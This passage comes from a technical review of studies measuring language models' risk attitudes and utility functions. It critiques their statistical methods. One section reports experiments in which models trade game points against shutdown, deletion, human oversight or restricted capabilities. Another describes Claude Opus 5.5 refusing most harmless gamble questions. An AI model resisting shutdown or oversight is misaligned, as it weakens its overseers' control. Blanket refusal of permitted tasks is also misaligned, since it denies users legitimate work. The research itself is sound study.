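One critic tested the objection by rewriting the options so that each stated who would be saved and who would die. In this informal rerun, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and between religions. The researchers reply that the new wording describes different states of the world, so the utilities need not match. They also report similar results when they specified that the people "would otherwise die". They say exchange rates move much closer to 1 when models reason before answering.

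The critic's wording is closer to an actual trade, because one group lives and the other dies. If the preference weakens when the prompt makes this explicit, the original rate is poor evidence of what the model would do in such a situation. The researchers may be right that the two prompts describe different states, but then the published rates apply only to the original kind of question and, because reasoning affects the results, only to answers given without it. These limits don't make the preferences harmless or imaginary. As the researchers point out, a hostile attitude towards a group can be worrying even if nobody has seen it lead to action.

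To test whether the utilities predict decisions, Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that utilities fitted to multiple-choice answers carry over to open-ended ones. But the choices were hypothetical, and naming a favourite shows only which option the model ranks first, not how many of one thing it would give up for another. Testing the claimed trade would require a task in which the model's own actions determine who gets help, with the numbers varied until it chooses each side equally often.

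## Certainty equivalents estimated from repeated choices

A direct way to measure a trade is to vary one amount until a model chooses each side equally often. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, did this with gambles for nine recent models and several older ones. Its basic question uses the lottery from the earlier examples, a 50% chance of 20 tokens and otherwise nothing.

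### From 550 answers to one amount

The model chooses between a fixed lottery and a sure amount, which runs from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one. It answers each of the eleven questions 50 times at temperature 1. This design is a price list, and the standard version gives each row its own prompt and shows both option orders equally often. The researchers then fit a logistic choice curve to the share of sure choices at each amount. The certainty equivalent is the amount at which the curve crosses 50%.

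The researchers measure uncertainty in the crossing in two ways. The bootstrap simulates 50 new answers at each amount from the observed shares, refits the curve, and repeats this 2,000 times to see how much the crossing moves. For the profile-likelihood interval, the researchers take a range of candidate crossings and find the slope that makes the observed answers most probable for each one. They keep a candidate if twice the loss in log-likelihood, compared with the best curve, is at most 3.84. The candidates they keep form a 95% interval.

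A fitted logistic curve nearly always crosses 50% somewhere, even if the answers make no sense. The researchers discard a curve from their summary profiles if the share of sure choices falls by more than five percentage points and more than 2.25 standard errors from one amount to the next higher one. They also discard curves that cross at the very end of the list, and those from models that take an obviously worse option at either end. The largest shift in the token experiments, 4.13 tokens, came from Qwen3-8B after the prompt linked tokens to another AI's future behaviour, but its curve was not monotone, so the shift has no clear meaning.

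### Why an expected-value maximiser scores 9.5

A respondent that maximises expected value gambles when the sure amount is 9 tokens and takes the sure amount when it is 11. At 10 tokens, the two options have the same expected value. If the respondent always takes the sure amount at this tie, the fitted curve crosses 50% halfway between 9 and 10, so the estimated certainty equivalent is 9.5. If it always gambles at the tie, the estimate is 10.5.

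GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's full-size model of that generation, scores 9.50. Its apparent risk premium of half a token is not evidence of risk aversion, and Mikaelson and colleagues treat such a score as risk neutral. But a slightly risk-averse model with a true certainty equivalent of 9.6 would get the same score.

Other studies also find that models favour the sure option at a tie. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), GPT-4o and o3 always chose the sure option when all the options had equal expected value, and one reply called this "a natural tie-breaker". *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) found a weaker tendency at equal expected value: GPT-5 nano gambled 14% of the time, GPT-5.2 28% and GPT-4o mini 57%. A model that splits its answers at the tie but is consistent elsewhere would score close to 10, because a steep curve that passes through 72% at 10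 tokens crosses 50% just below 10 tokens, so a score of 9.5 requires nearly unanimous answers at the tie.

The effect is easier to miss in another part of the study. To compare gambles of different sizes, Mikaelson and colleagues rescale each certainty equivalent so that the worst payoff is 0 and the best is 1. For even gambles, 0.5 is risk neutral. On plain gambles over dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash score between 0.475 and 0.479, and the researchers count both among the models that are "mildly risk averse". But a certainty equivalent of 9.5 for a gamble between 0 and 20 scores exactly 0.475, so this mild aversion is probably the same way of breaking ties.

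Larger amounts would distinguish cautious tie-breaking from a real risk premium. If the lottery paid 2,000 tokens and the sure amounts near 1,000 were one token apart, the estimated certainty equivalent would be 999.5 for a model that only breaks ties cautiously and about 950 for one with a real risk premium of 5%.

### Why the noisier model has the narrower interval

When GPT-5.6 Sol chooses for itself, the 95% interval for its certainty equivalent is 9.02 to 9.98 tokens. Claude Opus 5's answers vary more, but its certainty equivalent of 9.10 has a narrower interval, 8.96 to 9.20.

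Suppose one model never takes a sure 9 tokens and always takes a sure 10, in 100 answers to each question. Steep curves that cross 50% at 9.1, 9.5 or 9.9 all make those answers almost certain, so the data can't exclude any of them. Now suppose a second model takes the sure 9 tokens 45 times out of 100 and the sure 10 tokens 95 times. The best-fitting curve crosses 50% at 9.06. A curve that crosses at 9.5 would have to predict rates equally far from 50% for the two questions, and twice its loss in log-likelihood is about 48, far above the cutoff of 3.84. Some randomness in the answers helps locate the crossing, because the frequencies show how far each amount is from it.

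As with any nearly deterministic model, finer steps would narrow the first model's interval, but more repeats would not. The bootstrap doesn't reveal this problem, because its simulated answers are nearly as unanimous as the real ones and the refitted curve keeps putting the switch at 9.5. A small bootstrap spread shows that repeating the procedure would give the same number, but the true switch could still be almost anywhere between 9 and 10.

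### Repeats and rewordings

Mikaelson and colleagues tested four leading models on changes that should not affect a real preference. In 37 versions, they rewrote the prompt, for instance as "5 in 10 times you receive 20 Tokens" or in the style of a legal document. In another 31, they left the prompt alone or added a sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday" or "My financial advisor will review your answer". The table gives, in tokens, the spread across repeats and the largest difference in certainty equivalent for each kind of change.

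| What varies | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats | 0.312 | 0.030 | 0.034 | 0.002 |
| Rewritten prompt | 0.860 | 0 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Option order | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One question at a time or all together | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response format | 0.431 | 0.185 | 0.022 | 0 |

The study's numbers show that Opus 5 is less stable than the others, although the text describes it as "substantially more stable." The numbers are spreads, so a larger number means less stability. When the options swap positions, Opus 5's certainty equivalent changes by more than its risk premium.

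The zeros also need caution, because with steps of one token, a model's threshold could move from 9.9 to 9.1 without changing any answer. The two wording rows leave out the 20% of versions with the most variable results, so they don't show how a model reacts to the wording that affects it most. But some of Opus 5's movement may be reasonable. One added sentence says that tokens convert into computing credits, and another says that they have no use, so a respondent that cares about computing credits has a reason to answer differently.

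None of the 68 versions of the question restates gains as losses, so stable answers across them don't rule out an effect from that change. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested this kind of rewording on seven models and found that it changed the risks each one recommended. In a follow-up with three of the models, answers differed much more between the two wordings than between repeats of the same wording. The three included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the effect is not confined to small models.

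### The trend across GPT models

To see how these traits changed over time, the researchers tested fifteen OpenAI models from five generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in three sizes. They varied the response format, the order of the options, whether they asked the questions together, and whether the model explained itself before answering.

The average certainty equivalent of the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-4.1's average implies a risk premium of 2.43 tokens, which is far too large to come from tie-breaking. Answers also became steadier over the generations and were steadier in larger models than in smaller ones.

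The smaller models' scores changed less regularly. The smallest size fell from 8.97 in the GPT-4 generation to 7.06 in GPT-5.4, becoming more cautious before it approached neutrality in GPT-5.6. The middle size began at 7.23 and rose to 10.02 one generation later. By GPT-5.6, all three sizes were within half a token of the neutral score.

### Larger stakes

A model's neutral score on 20 tokens does not predict its choices over $10 million. In a separate experiment, the gamble paid either half or 1.5 times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The sure amounts were spaced 2.5% of the expected value apart, so tie-breaking could account for a premium of at most 1.25%.

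GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral at $10 and had a risk premium of about 8% at $10 million, which means it would accept about $9.2 million in place of an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. The premium rose from about 5% to 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every scale.

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the leading models may reproduce human caution about large sums, or that training for safe behaviour may have made them careful when more is at stake. But Holt and Laury's participants did not become more cautious when the large sums were hypothetical, and the models faced only hypothetical sums. The models could still have learned this caution from financial advice. In support of the second idea, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) studied 50 models in *AI as Decision-Maker*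 and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk averse.

The risk neutrality of the two smaller models in the stakes experiment may be an effect of the prompt, which stated the gamble's expected value. Neither was risk neutral on plain dollar gambles in another part of the study. Llama 4 Maverick valued an even chance of $400 or nothing at about $123, and Qwen3-8B took the sure amount every time, however low it was.

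### Other beneficiaries and added consequences

In the next experiments, the gamble stayed at 20 tokens or nothing, but the prompt changed who would receive the tokens. The model chose for itself, for a human it represented, or for another AI.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
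| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Five of the nine models distinguished between recipients, and all five were most cautious when choosing for a human. The models were told to estimate what the recipient would want, so the lower certainty equivalents for humans may reflect a forecast of human caution more than the model's own attitude to risk.

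Llama's drop from 10.44 to 9.58 could come almost entirely from its answers at 10 tokens, because two expected-value maximisers that break the tie there in opposite ways would get almost exactly those scores on this ladder. Opus 5, Kimi and GLM score below 9 when choosing for a human, so they turned down gambles with a higher expected value than the option they chose.

The researchers then made the tokens valuable to the recipient. For an AI recipient, more tokens meant more graphics processors (GPUs) or stronger steering of its future answers towards helpful behaviour. For a human, each token was worth $10. Of 42 comparisons that passed the checks, 20 showed a reliable shift, and 18 of those were towards caution. Most shifts were small, and only two exceeded one token. Both were for Opus 5 when the tokens controlled steering, with a shift of 1.06 tokens when the recipient was itself and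 1.18 when it was another AI.

GPT-5.6 Sol did not react to any consequence. The bootstrap interval for each of its shifts runs from −0.18 to 0.16 tokens, which is far too narrow for the reason given above. Its threshold could have moved by most of a token between two of the amounts on offer. The data do show that no consequence made it refuse a gamble worth, on average, one token more than the sure amount.

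These shifts don't necessarily reflect only changes in attitude to risk either. If a model places little value on steering beyond a moderate amount, the second ten tokens are worth less to it than the first ten, and that alone will make its choices cautious.

### When a model refuses to choose

Claude Opus 5.5 refused so many questions that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis. When the tokens had no stated use, it refused every call in which it chose for itself and 69% of those in which it chose for a human. In realistic scenarios, it refused 70% of calls about AI matters, such as its computing power or reputation, and 33% of those about human matters. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 calls on the same prompts.

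The refusals depended heavily on the order of the options. In a scenario about how many decisions an AI may make without review, the model refused 89% of calls when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. It refused up to a third of calls even on some plain numerical gambles.

The description of this as "more extreme risk aversion" in the study's introduction is hard to defend. A refusal is a choice of neither the sure amount nor the gamble, and the refusals came from a safety filter that returns no explanation. Dropping the refusals and fitting a curve to the remaining answers could also bias the result, because the calls that pass the filter may differ from those that don't.

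### Are newer models steadier because they compute expected value?

Mikaelson and colleagues noticed that the GPT models became more consistent and more risk neutral over the same period, and propose one cause for both. A model that calculates 0.5 × 20 = 10 and compares the result with the sure amount will give the same answer whatever the wording or order. Its consistency would then come from arithmetic rather than a stable attitude to risk.

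Results from the early models provide some support. These models were closer to risk neutrality when they explained their reasoning before answering or saw all the sure amounts together, both of which make the calculation easier. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) independently found that reasoning models tend to maximise expected payoff and are less affected by order and framing than conversational models. It also suggests that training a model to reason may matter more than its release date.

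A second test used 13 realistic scenarios, in fields from medicine to wildlife conservation, and eight token questions. The researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families, with plain numerical gambles as the baseline. Adding a scenario shifted the certainty equivalent in 65 of 131 usable cases for the older models and 43 of 141 for the newer ones. For the newer GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models, the only scenario with a clear effect was a pension fund's choice of investment.

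Older models could already calculate expected values. Two other language models classified the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value. Most of the models that made these choices stated an expected value in at least 93% of them and rarely got it wrong, but they let details of the scenario outweigh it. GPT-4o ignored the scenario altogether in 35% of the replies where it chose the option with the higher expected value, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6. The difference must therefore be that newer models act on the calculation more often.

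The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning may not reveal what produced an answer. Their explanation also does not cover some stable answers. In scenarios where a low result had a stated drastic consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, models avoided the gamble despite its higher expected value, and rewording barely changed their answers. In purpose-built scenarios where a low result was only a smaller quantity, rewording moved answers by 15% to 24% of the range. Mikaelson and colleagues conclude that any single clear rule makes a model stable, whether or not the rule is to maximise expected value.

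That wider version fits the data better but predicts less, because it doesn't predict which rule a model will adopt. GLM-5.2 scores a neutral 9.50 when it chooses tokens for itself, yet it values an even chance of $400 or nothing at about $65. Opus 5, a recent model, often recognises that the gamble has a higher expected value and declines it anyway. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that equally capable models took systematically different attitudes to risk across three tasks, so improving capability doesn't by itself make models risk-neutral.

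Lotteries that require harder arithmetic would help test whether GPT-5.6 Sol's answers are stable because it calculates. If so, its answers should vary more for a lottery with six awkward payoffs and probabilities, especially when it has no room to work through the arithmetic. They should become stable again when the prompt states the expected value.

### A utility function or a sum

A model that always compares expected numbers of tokens satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms for those gambles, with a utility function that is linear in tokens. This is true whether the model values tokens or treats the prompt as an arithmetic exercise. Mikaelson and colleagues argue that maximising the expected amount of a good is strong evidence of risk neutrality if the good is unlikely to become more valuable as the amount grows.

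A risk-neutral respondent's certainty equivalent can depend on which number describes the outcome. In the pension scenario, one fund returns either 12% or 2% a year for ten years, with equal chances. The average annual return is 7%. But $1 grows to $3.11 in the good case and $1.22 in the bad one, for an average of $2.16, the same as a certain return of 8% a year. A risk-neutral respondent is therefore indifferent at a certain return of 7% if it averages annual returns, and at 8% if it averages final wealth.

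The researchers found 82 replies, 74 of them in this scenario, that calculated something more specific than the plain average, such as wealth after compounding. An analyst could test for this by offering a guaranteed 7.5% return against the risky fund, with outcomes stated once as annual returns and once as final wealth. A respondent with a utility function over what the pensioners receive should choose the same fund both times, while one that averages whatever numbers the prompt contains will take the guaranteed return in the first version and the risky fund in the second.

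Opus 5's answers to the question about unreviewed decisions suggest something other than risk aversion. It preferred a guaranteed 14 independent decisions out of 100 to an even chance of 80 or 10, which average 45. It wrote that it did not value independence for its own sake and that oversight catches errors. If so, it does not want more independent decisions, and the usual formula would make its view of oversight look like extreme risk aversion. Gemini 3.8 Flash, offered a guaranteed 34, calculated the average of 45 and took the gamble.

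### One gamble, one point

Even a perfectly measured certainty equivalent reveals little of a utility function. Set u(0) = 0 and u(20) = 1. Opus 5's result for its own tokens then gives

u(9.10) = 0.5.

Many curves pass through that point. The curve could be nearly straight on both sides of it, or it could rise steeply at first and then level off before 9.10. Finding more points would take gambles that split each half of the scale, which the study did not include. In the study's tables, u denotes the position of the certainty equivalent between the payoffs, though it could be mistaken for utility. For Opus 5 that position is 0.455, while an even gamble's certainty equivalent always has a utility halfway between the utilities of the gamble's payoffs.

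The study's plain numerical gambles, such as $60 or $140 and $85 or $115, cover sixteen combinations of expected value and spread, but they don't determine a utility scale either. Each certainty equivalent relates the utilities of three amounts, and the gambles share too few amounts to determine the whole utility curve without assuming a family of functions. The two outcomes of every gamble are also equally likely, so the data can't separate the curve's shape from probability weighting.

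Choice frequencies also cannot fill in the missing points for most of these models, because most of the leading models go from always gambling to always taking the sure amount within one step. Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek switch gradually in several of the experiments. Mikaelson and colleagues write that a price list with a fitted certainty equivalent "cannot be used as a reliable benchmark" of a model's attitude to risk. They use it to profile how cautious a model is on average, whether any subject reverses its attitude, and how gradually it switches.

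### Curves without a usable trade-off

A year earlier, in a related study, *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had tried to find switching points for outcomes that concern the models themselves. They told eight models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to choose 1, 2 or 3 and to maximise their points, which equalled the number chosen. In five versions of the game, choosing 3 brought a penalty: human oversight, shutdown, deletion, restricted capabilities or reduced GPU power. In the sixth, choosing 2 brought a reward of free time. The strength of the penalty or reward ran from 0 to 10, and each model answered 50 times at each level.

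This produced 48 choice curves. In 23 of them, the strength of the penalty or reward had a statistically significant effect on how often the model chose 3. Fifteen of these had a switching point between 0 and 10 according to the text, although the table of results shows sixteen. The researchers then classified the curves by the size and smoothness of the change:

| Classification | Curves |
|---|---|
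| Large, gradual trade-off | 1 |
| Trade-off at a clear threshold | 4 |
| Significant but weak or irregular trade-off | 17 |
| No trade-off | 26 |

Only the first five counted as coherent. The gradual one was Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restricted capabilities. Across all four classes, 22 curves were unstable, which usually meant that the share choosing 3 went up and down as the penalty grew. A logistic fit to such a curve still returns a switching point, but the model may have changed its answer several times on either side of it.

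The flat curves are harder to interpret. They may come from models with no preference about the penalty, but the prompt also told them to maximise their points, and a model that simply obeyed would choose 3 at every level. A model might also dislike a penalty too little to give up a point for it. In both cases the indifference point lies outside the range, so the experiment can't measure it.

Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck also tested whether models avoided penalties only to protect their future scores, by telling them it was the final round. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers take as partial support for that explanation. But they collected only 10 answers per level in this test, instead of 50. The estimated slope hardly changed, from −0.20 to −0.16, and the smaller sample alone would have removed most of its statistical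 significance.

Of the six versions, only deletion involves a stated chance, so it comes closest to a standard gamble. The model chooses between 2 points for certain and 3 points with some chance of losing its weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched to the certain 2 points when the chance of deletion was somewhere between 40% and 50%. If 3 points without deletion has a utility of 1 and 3 points with deletion has a utility of 0, indifference at 45% would give the certain 2 points a utility of 0.55, making the loss of one point in a game almost half as bad as being deleted. More likely, the model followed the instruction to maximise points until the chance reached 50%, a conspicuous place to stop, and the 0.55 doesn't measure how much it values its weights.

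## Whether one utility function fits a model's choices and predicts its behaviour

Choices between gambles yield a utility scale only if they obey expected utility theory. Independence has been the most problematic of the theory's four axioms when applied to people, and noisy answers make it hard to test. Even if a model passes that test, a different procedure may produce a different scale, and a scale that fits the model's answers about gambles may not predict what it does in other tasks.

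### Testing independence when answers vary

The common-ratio test begins with a choice between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000. The analyst then divides both chances of winning by four, which gives a choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. With u(0) = 0, the expected utilities are u(3,000) and 0.8·u(4,000) in the first choice, and a quarter of those values in the second. An agent that satisfies independence therefore chooses the same prize both times. Many people take the certain $3,000 in the first choice but switch to the $4,000 lottery in the second.

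Probability weighting can cause this switch. The weighting function from the earlier examples turns 80% into 0.69, 25% into 0.27 and 20% into 0.23. A respondent with these weights and linear utility values the 80% chance of $4,000 at about $2,750, so it takes the certain $3,000. In the diluted pair, it values the $4,000 lottery at about $940 and the $3,000 lottery at about $820, so it takes the $4,000 lottery.

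With a language model, the analyst compares two choice frequencies instead of two answers. As with the diluted lotteries discussed earlier, additive noise moves the second frequency closer to 50% even if the model satisfies independence. With logistic noise, a model that chooses the $3,000 option 80% of the time in the original pair would choose it 59% of the time in the diluted pair. A difference between the two frequencies therefore doesn't by itself show that the model violates independence.

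Frequencies on opposite sides of 50% are stronger evidence, because additive noise and lapses pull a frequency towards 50% but never past it. Suppose the model answers each pair 100 times, with both option orders, and takes the $3,000 option 80% of the time in the original pair and 35% in the diluted one. The 35% would be about three standard errors below 50%. A frequency of 45% would not be convincing, because it would be only about one standard error below.

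Comparing indifference points is better. The analyst varies the sure amount against the 80% chance of $4,000 until the answers split evenly, then does the same with the smaller prize in the diluted pair. If independence holds and the noise is additive, both series give the same amount. The respondent with weighted probabilities would be indifferent at about $2,750 in the original series and $3,430 in the diluted one. The drawback is that the diluted series needs about 16 times as many answers for the same precision, because its choice curve is only a quarter as steep.

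Reasoning models can fail both versions of the test even if no single chain violates independence. Suppose 60% of a model's chains focus on safety and favour the $3,000 option by 4 on the log-odds scale, while the other 40% focus on expected value and favour the $4,000 lottery by 16. The model takes the $3,000 option 59% of the time. Dilution cuts the gaps to 1 and 4, and the frequency falls to 45%, because the safety chains now choose the $3,000 option less consistently while the others still almost always choose the lottery. An analyst who sees this reversal should read the chains and check whether it also occurs among those that reason the same way.

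### Axiom tests with the goal written into the prompt

Tak and colleagues tested all four axioms on several families of models. For completeness, they asked each question in both orders and counted a failure if the choice changed or the model called the options incomparable. For transitivity, they looked for cycles among three options, some of them moral, such as telling a lie that saves a life. For continuity, they offered a choice between $20 and a lottery that paid either $30 or $10, raised the chance of $30 in steps of five percentage points, and checked whether the model switched only once. For independence, they mixed both options with the same third lottery and checked whether the choice stayed the same.

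Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answered directly. Tak and colleagues concluded that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements, and they fitted utilities only to reasoning models.

The scores are weak evidence that the reasoning models have von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities of their own. The prompts for the continuity and independence questions gave the model the goal of maximising its monetary gain. That instruction supplies a utility function, so a high score shows that the model can apply it. The published independence example is also easy, because the choice is between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The $30 lottery dominates, so even a respondent that badly distorted probabilities would choose it. The common-ratio pair would be a harder test.

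The same study's other gambles set no goal, which makes them more informative. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, switched sharply from choosing the sure amount to choosing the gamble at the point where their expected values were equal. Its fitted utility and probability-weighting curves were both close to straight lines.

But these gambles paid either one prize or nothing, so they can't fully separate utility from probability weighting. A respondent that took the square root of both the prize G and its probability p would compare √p·√G with √S, where S is the sure amount. It would gamble exactly when pG exceeded S, just as a risk-neutral respondent does, and it would also pass the common-ratio test. A gamble with two prizes could tell them apart. The risk-neutral respondent would value an even chance of $20 or $10 at $15. The other would value it at about $16.70, if the weight not given to the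 $20 goes to the $10. Nothing suggests that Qwen3-4B takes square roots, but the fitted curves don't rule it out.

A model that satisfies the axioms can also have different utility functions under different prompts. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to show an emotion, its axiom scores fell only modestly, but a prompt to show fear almost stopped it from gambling.

### Fitting prospect theory

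A model that violates independence might still follow a more flexible theory. In prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, an agent values gains and losses relative to a reference point and weights their probabilities. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) fitted a version with three parameters. A gain of x has the value x^σ, a loss of x has the value −λx^σ, and γ controls the probability weights. A λ above 1 means loss aversion. When γ = 1, the weights equal the probabilities, and the theory reduces to expected utility over gains and losses.

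The researchers gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries from an economic experiment in Vietnam, presenting each pair 256 times. The table gives the fitted parameters and two measures of fit. The mean error is the average difference between predicted and observed choice frequencies. The pseudo-R² is the proportional improvement in log-likelihood over predicting 50% every time.

| Respondent | σ | λ | γ | Mean error | Pseudo-R² |
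|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (earlier study) | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

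Wang, Lin and colleagues call a fit reliable if the mean error is at most 0.20 and the pseudo-R² is at least 0.10. The fits for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B meet neither criterion, and the researchers conclude that prospect theory does not describe language models in general.

A model can pass these criteria and still have implausible parameters. Qwen2.5 7B has the smallest mean error, but its λ implies that a loss counts for a hundredth of an equal gain, and its γ gives a 50% chance a weight of only 0.13. It may be easy to fit because its answers depend little on the lotteries, which would be consistent with its low pseudo-R². A model that split its answers 70–30 on every question would have a pseudo-R² of about 0.12 even if the theory predicted its frequencies perfectly. GPT-5 mini's λ is exactly 4, which looks like the upper limit of the search rather than an estimate.

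More seriously, the fitted formula has no noise scale. It sets the log odds of a choice equal to the difference in value, so it can fit noisier answers only if the preference parameters change. Suppose a risk-neutral respondent with a noise scale of 10 tokens chooses between a sure 10 tokens and a 50% chance of 40. It gambles 73% of the time. With linear utility, the formula would predict gambling more than 99.99% of the time. To match the 73%, an analyst has to lower σ to about 0.65, which makes the risk-neutral respondent look risk averse. All seven models have a σ between 0.43 and 0.60, and it's unclear from the study how much of this is risk aversion and how much is noise. The bootstrap intervals don't help, because they are calculated on the assumption that the formula is right.

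The instructions also limit what the results cover. Wang, Lin and colleagues had GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash reason before answering but forbade them to calculate expected values. This restriction matches experiments in which people answer quickly, but it removes the calculation that many reasoning models rely on.

In a further test, the researchers replaced numerical probabilities with phrases such as "highly likely". To measure what a phrase meant to a model, they had it choose between a numerical chance of a prize and a "highly likely" chance of the same prize, and varied the number until its answers split evenly. The prize was the same in both options, so its utility cancelled out. When they put the phrases into the original lotteries, σ usually changed little, but λ and γ often shifted. Part of the shift may come from rescaling, because a lottery's probabilities have to sum to 100%.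 Phrases measured separately at 30% and 90%, for example, would be entered in the fit as 25% and 75%.

### Choosing among families of utility functions

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, did include a noise parameter, and they fitted many families of utility functions to models' choices on randomly generated lotteries. The table shows how often the best family predicted a model's choice on lotteries left out of the fit.

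| Model | Accuracy | Best family |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 69.6% | Epstein–Zin |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 93.9% | Epstein–Zin |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 74.9% | Constant relative risk aversion |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 82.7% | Constant relative risk aversion |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 73.7% | Epstein–Zin |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 60.1% | SAHA |

Constant relative risk aversion is the power family that Holt and Laury used. Wang, Li and Chen explain that the Epstein–Zin function combines all the outcomes of a lottery instead of giving each amount its own utility. An analyst therefore couldn't plot a utility curve for this function, which gives the best prediction in the table.

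The researchers infer that base models and reasoning models follow more complicated rules than any of these families allow. Noise could also explain the low figures. If a model splits its answers 62–38 on a typical question, no theory can predict more than 62% of them, and 60.1% would be close to that limit. Repeating each question would show the limit, and an analyst could then check whether a utility function predicts a model's choices about as well as the model's own earlier answers do.

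### Feelings, questionnaires and gambles

A utility function might fit a model's choices about gambles well, yet another procedure might produce a different scale. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* compares gambles with ratings of how it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. The ratings run from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy).

When nine models trained to follow instructions rated each sum of money in a separate prompt, their ratings rose steeply for small amounts and then flattened, with fitted power exponents from 0.01 to 0.37. A model whose utility had an exponent of 0.2 would be extremely cautious, valuing a 50% chance of £12 at 12 × 0.5⁵, or about 38 pence. But five of the nine, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble in at least 94% of trials where it had the higher expected value and in at most 10% of those where it had the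 lower.

Losses also count for less in the models' ratings than in their choices. Eight of the nine models gave gains stronger ratings than losses of the same size. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rated large gains at about 50 and large losses at about −26. If these ratings were utilities, a model would readily accept a coin toss for equal stakes. But the λ estimated from the models' choices ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, so most models weighed gains and losses about equally or leaned slightly towards avoiding losses.

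The curvature depended on how the researchers asked for the ratings. They also tried two other methods with GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5. When the model could see its earlier answers, the average exponents rose to between 0.34 and 0.56. When it rated all the sums in a single prompt, they rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, which makes the utility curve almost a straight line. With an exponent of 0.98, the 50% chance of £12 would be worth £5.92, close to what the models' choices imply.

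The joint ratings may agree with the gambles only because the model does similar arithmetic in both tasks, so the agreement does not necessarily confirm the scale. A model that sees a list of sums can make its ratings proportional to them, and a model that chooses by expected value also treats money proportionally. A model's own ratings did not reliably explain its choices better than the amounts of money did. The only exception was Kimi K2.5 when it could see its earlier answers, and in that case a money-based model fitted separately to each simulated participant did at least as well.

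Psychological questionnaires are coarser still. Wang, Li and Chen gave their six models a 13-item questionnaire that financial planners use to measure risk tolerance. With neutral instructions, the scores ranged only from 22.7 to 27.8, which put every model in the "average" category. Yet fitting the models' choices between lotteries required three different families of utility functions, and some models were much more predictable than others. Being in the same questionnaire category is therefore weak evidence that two models would accept the same gamble.

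### Models that may answer "equal" or "depends"

Most of these procedures force the model to choose. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when it can decline. They had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then choose actions in 3,000 written dilemmas where those values conflict. In some versions, the models could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends".

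In the abstract comparisons, models gave these neutral answers 48% to 100% of the time. Gemma 3 4B mostly chose "Equal Preference", and Qwen3 8B mostly chose "Depends". Only "Equal Preference" means indifference, which the completeness axiom allows. If "Depends" means that the model has no ranking without more information, forcing a choice creates a complete ranking that didn't exist.

Allowing neutral answers changed how well a model's highly ranked values matched its choices in the dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, the rank correlation was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could be neutral in the abstract comparisons but not in the dilemmas. Mahajan and colleagues explain that leaving out neutral answers removes weak comparisons, so the ranking reflects strong priorities. But when models could be neutral in both parts, the correlation fell to around zero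 or below for many of them.

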